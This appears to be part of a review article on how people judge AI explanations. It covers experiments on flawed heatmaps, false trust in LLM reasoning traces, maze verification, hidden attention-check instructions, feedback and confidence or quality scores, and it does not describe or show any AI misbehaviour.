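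Some participants in the heatmap experiment predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong rule when researchers asked which one the AI had used. A teacher who checks only a trainee's answers could miss this misunderstanding. In the architecture study, people who had seen wrong explanations classified new buildings about as well as those who had seen only labels, but described the styles less accurately.

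### Do most people explain the flaw away?

Chen and colleagues' claim that most people reconcile a flawed explanation with a correct decision is partly about what people do and partly about how they think.

In most of the experiments that measured acceptance of correct decisions, the majority of people accepted them despite the flawed explanation. In the architecture study, where the AI was always right, people who saw wrong explanations agreed with it on 86% of the buildings. The rates in the bird study look lower, but they leave out people whose first answer was already right. If those people kept their answers, and if participants' first answers were as accurate on these birds as on the others, both experts and non-experts accepted roughly two thirds of the right answers that came with flawed images.

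People do not always accept a correct decision with a flawed explanation. In the chocolate-factory experiments, when faults were hard to see, participants rejected about half of the correct decisions that came with a misplaced box, perhaps because they could see that the chocolate bar in the box was intact. A beginner judging the label on a bird or a building has no such obvious reason to reject it.

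A flawed explanation can affect trust even when people accept most of the AI's correct decisions. In the architecture study, people rejected 14% of the AI's correct labels when the explanation was wrong and 7.5% when it was right (p = .021). But they also rejected 12% when there was no explanation, which was not significantly different from 14%. Wrong explanations may therefore have removed the benefit of an explanation without making people much more suspicious than they were with no explanation. The bird study had no group that saw the AI's answer alone, so it is impossible to tell whether its flawed images created doubt or merely failed to reassure people.

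Results on trust also vary. In the architecture study, average trust was 47% of the maximum with wrong explanations and 49% with correct ones. In the moral-judgment experiment, flaws in the reasoning for a correct verdict clearly lowered trust. That experiment asked participants directly about errors, which may explain much of the difference. In the earlier research that Baer and colleagues review, some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical ones reduced it.

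None of these experiments directly measured whether people reconciled the explanation with the decision. Someone who accepts a right answer may have made sense of the flawed explanation, but they may also have missed the flaw, ignored the explanation or already known the answer. The lower scores for describing architectural styles are the closest thing to evidence of reconciliation, because they suggest that some people accepted the wrong reason along with the right label, but people who never noticed a problem could also have done this.

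Participants who saw wrong explanations also rated the architecture task as more demanding than those who saw correct ones (34% of the maximum versus 28%). The extra effort could have come from trying to fit the explanation to the label, or equally from checking the explanation against the reference descriptions and deciding to ignore it.

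## What leads users to notice a misleading explanation

Designers often present explanations as a safeguard: if the system is wrong, the user will see that the reasons are bad and reject the decision. That argument needs three premises:

1. The flaw is visible in the explanation to someone who looks for it.
2. Checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task without it.
3. The user actually checks.

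Checking is useless if the first premise fails, and a careful user might as well do the task alone if the second fails. If the third fails, the other two premises don't matter.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of these, the explanation allowed verification, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which weakens the evidence for their argument.

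### Can users see the flaw?

Whether a flaw is visible depends on the question the AI is answering as well as the explanation. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can quickly confirm the answer. The other labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Patient B's heatmap has the same problem, because the haze it marks is also real.

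*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, from May 2026, tested whether text explanations help people who can't easily check the answer. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a very difficult entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person judged whether eight AI answers were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

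- **Answer alone.**
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before its answer.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** an after-the-fact case for the answer, also by another model.
- **Two-sided ("dual") explanation:** after-the-fact reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

The main measure was false trust:

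false trust = wrong AI answers that the user accepts ÷ all AI answers that the user accepts

The false-trust rate differs from over-reliance, which is calculated as a share of all wrong AI answers. Because half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would have a false-trust rate of about 50%.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance (%) | Under-reliance (%) | False trust (%) |
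|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2 | 39.6 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0 | 25.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary | 51.0 | 34.0 | 43.6 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0 | 26.0 | 43.9 |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9 | 32.3 | 40.9 |

The researchers write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures false trust was highest in the group without explanations. Traces left over-reliance almost unchanged and reduced under-reliance by about 15 points.

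They also conclude that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people accepted right answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones with either two-sided explanations or traces, compared with 6 points more often with the answer alone.

There is better evidence that two-sided explanations are safer than one-sided ones, since people accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with them (p = .017). People given two-sided explanations were also significantly more accurate than people who saw the answer alone (60.4% compared with 53.1%, p = .032), but their over-reliance was not significantly lower (p = .156).

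Users rejected about 6 more of every 100 right answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If this increase and the 11.1-point increase in rejections of wrong answers are both real and stay constant, two-sided explanations improve accuracy only when the system is right less than about 64% of the time (11.1 ÷ (11.1 + 6.3)).

A two-sided explanation doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw, because the model had to give reasons against every answer, including the right ones. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. Objections like these may make people more cautious without showing them where an error is.

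#### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows their false-trust rates.

| What participants saw | Knew it (%) | Might solve it (%) | Could not solve it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 29.2 | 51.0 | 54.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 33.3 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
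| Summary | 21.4 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| One-sided explanation | 33.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | 28.6 | 35.7 | 45.9 |

People who knew the solution needed an explanation less and judged 80% of the answers correctly without one. Two-sided explanations worked best for people who might have solved the problem. Among those who could not, traces led to slightly less false trust and slightly higher accuracy than two-sided explanations, while one-sided explanations gave almost no protection. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons, and the figures for people who knew the solution probably rest on few judgments.

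#### Misleading signs of quality

People may also look for the wrong signs. Participants rated one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and reasoning traces only 56.5% of the time, although they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanations. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). An unhelpful trace may therefore have warned them that the answer could be wrong. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

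Other experiments suggest that people use poor cues. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with AI and found that the features of explanations that predicted a right answer differed from those that people trusted. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were right.

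### Is checking easier than doing the task?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) stated the second premise early and clearly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. An explanation that is as hard to check as the task is to do will therefore not help much.

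They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its supposed route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

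The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes but made no clear difference in the easy and medium ones. This fits the argument, because following a highlighted line saves a lot of work in a large maze but very little in a small one. In another experiment, a larger bonus for each correct answer (50 cents instead of 1 cent) also reduced over-reliance.

Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlights. Over-reliance was higher with the directions than with highlights in both medium and hard mazes, and no lower than with the answer alone. Since both formats gave the same route, the difference came from how easy each was to check. This comparison of pictures and text is fairer than those in the X-ray and tutoring experiments, but participants in this task had to trace the text onto a picture step by step.

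The researchers then made the errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown about three wrong answers, so the true rate could still be 7% or more. The blue line also required a system that could detect where its own route had failed, and such a system could have withheld the answer instead.

The mazes also suited checking unusually well because a right answer always came with a valid route. Anyone who saw a route cross a wall could safely reject the answer, unlike people who saw a flawed explanation in the bird study. Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured over-reliance and did not set out to measure under-reliance. However, accuracy in the hard mazes rose with highlights, so people cannot have rejected enough right answers to cancel out the benefit.

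A better layout can also make text easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to school maths problems. The error detection rate was 73.5% for those who read ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% for those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram of linked steps. The diagram group was also faster, taking 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7. Nine tenths of the solutions in the collection contained an error, so the experiment shows little about how often people would reject sound reasoning.

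### Do users check?

The evidence on the third premise is discouraging. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades and other data. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation. Others saw which facts had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlights in the table of data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covers 283 people, who each made predictions about 15 students. Spillner and Ringe also worked on the Eurovision experiment.

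In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. Eighty-seven percent of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

Participants were not necessarily careless. The hidden instruction accompanied the easiest case, in which everyone had predicted correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's predictions, but they would have done about as well by copying the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

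People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. That is reasonable if they are trying to settle a disagreement, but it also means they pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake, which is when a visible flaw could be most useful.

Spending longer on an explanation didn't reliably help people judge it. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times with bar charts and 4.0 times with text, partly because text takes longer to read. Bar charts and text also made them more likely to switch to the AI's prediction. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. They rejected few right predictions, but the text barely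 helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

#### Making people check

One proposed remedy is "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people have to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on photographs of meals in which the AI listed ingredients as its explanation. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people also followed fewer correct predictions.

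Cognitive forcing may not make errors easy to spot. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested it on AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Participants generally judged the text less accurately when it contained planted errors than when it had none.

#### Learning from feedback

People might check more effectively if they found out afterwards whether the AI had been right. Over many decisions, they could see which flaws tend to accompany wrong ones, which they cannot tell from a single explanation. The maze participants learned during practice whether each answer was correct, and the AI made at least one mistake, so people in the highlight group could see what a bad route looked like.

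Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 earlier studies. They first circulated the analysis in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Their score compares people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. A positive score means the combination did better. Scores are in standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be combined.

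| Studies with explanations | Average score | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations, which suggests that it works by helping people learn to use the explanations.

This is weak evidence of cause and effect. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them compared people who got it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other characteristics, one at a time. The analysis combines visual and text explanations, and its score doesn't separate accepting wrong AI decisions from rejecting right ones, so it can't show whether feedback increased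 under-reliance. Feedback may also be hard to provide in practice, since a doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never.

### Showing less, or showing something else

If people can't or won't check an explanation, it might be better to replace it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with confidence figures, the probabilities the AI gave to each possible answer.

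In a first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw a heatmap or text explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

In a second experiment, 100 students were divided into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw its answer either by itself or with text, a heatmap or confidence figures. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. People corrected 16.2% of its errors when they saw text and 37.5% when they saw confidence figures, but the correction rate did not differ significantly across the four AI groups (p = .055). Accuracy did not differ significantly either, so neither the text nor the heatmaps clearly improved on the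 answer alone.

The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% may also have other causes. Participants counted as correcting an error only if they rejected the AI's answer and found the right one, so these percentages understate how often people noticed a problem. Confidence figures can help people find the right answer by showing the AI's second choice. The text and the confidence figures also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to correct.

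People rejected 24.2% of the AI's right answers when shown confidence figures and 15.8% when shown text, but again there was no significant difference across the groups. Taken at face value, these results would favour confidence figures only if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time (21.3 ÷ (21.3 + 8.4)).

The result reversed in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

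| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 37.5 | 48.5 |
| Text by the AI | 47.5 | 10.8 | 72.5 |
| Text by an expert | 36.2 | 31.7 | 55.5 |
| Confidence figures | 35.0 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

People were significantly more accurate with the AI's written explanations than with anything else, and they didn't appear to reject more right answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a question in words, whereas they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture, which fits the maze results. The confidence figures were also poor for these questions, since the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

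Explaining an AI's uncertainty does not always affect users' confidence or how much they say they rely on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no significant difference in either measure between explanations of why an AI was uncertain, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation.

Another option is to withhold the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. Withholding the answer prevents people from directly following a wrong one, but they also lose the direct benefit of seeing a right one. The comparison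 did not test visual or text explanations.

#### Quality scores for users who cannot see the image

Blind users who ask an AI about a photograph cannot check its explanation against the image. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing Without Seeing*, proposed giving such users a score for the quality of each text explanation. The score combines two measures:

- **Visual fidelity** is the share of details in the explanation that a second AI model confirms by looking at the image.
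- **Contrastiveness** is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the possible answers.

Suppose an AI says that a photograph shows noon and mentions a clock and short shadows. If a second model confirms the clock but not the shadows, fidelity is 0.5. If the explanation supports "noon" no more strongly than each of the three other options, contrastiveness is 0.25. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.125, a warning the user could not have got from the text alone.

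The researchers tested the scores on online participants who were sighted or whose vision was not specified, without showing them the images. On one set of 100 questions, half of which the AI had answered correctly, showing the combined score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points compared with the explanation alone. They accepted fewer wrong answers (over-reliance fell by 15.4 points) and rejected fewer right ones (under-reliance fell by 5.3 points). These figures exclude "unsure" responses, so they would not show whether the score made people less willing to decide.

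The benefit seems to come from how well the score predicts whether the answer is right. Relabelling the same scores as "AI confidence" barely changed the results. The score therefore works more by having another model check for flaws than by helping people find them.

The quality of the second model is therefore crucial. In their user study, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to check explanations of answers from LLaVA, a much smaller model. On photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, fidelity scores were 24 points higher for LLaVA's right answers than for its wrong ones. When GPT-4o checked explanations of its own answers to the same kind of question, the gap was only 2 points and not significant.
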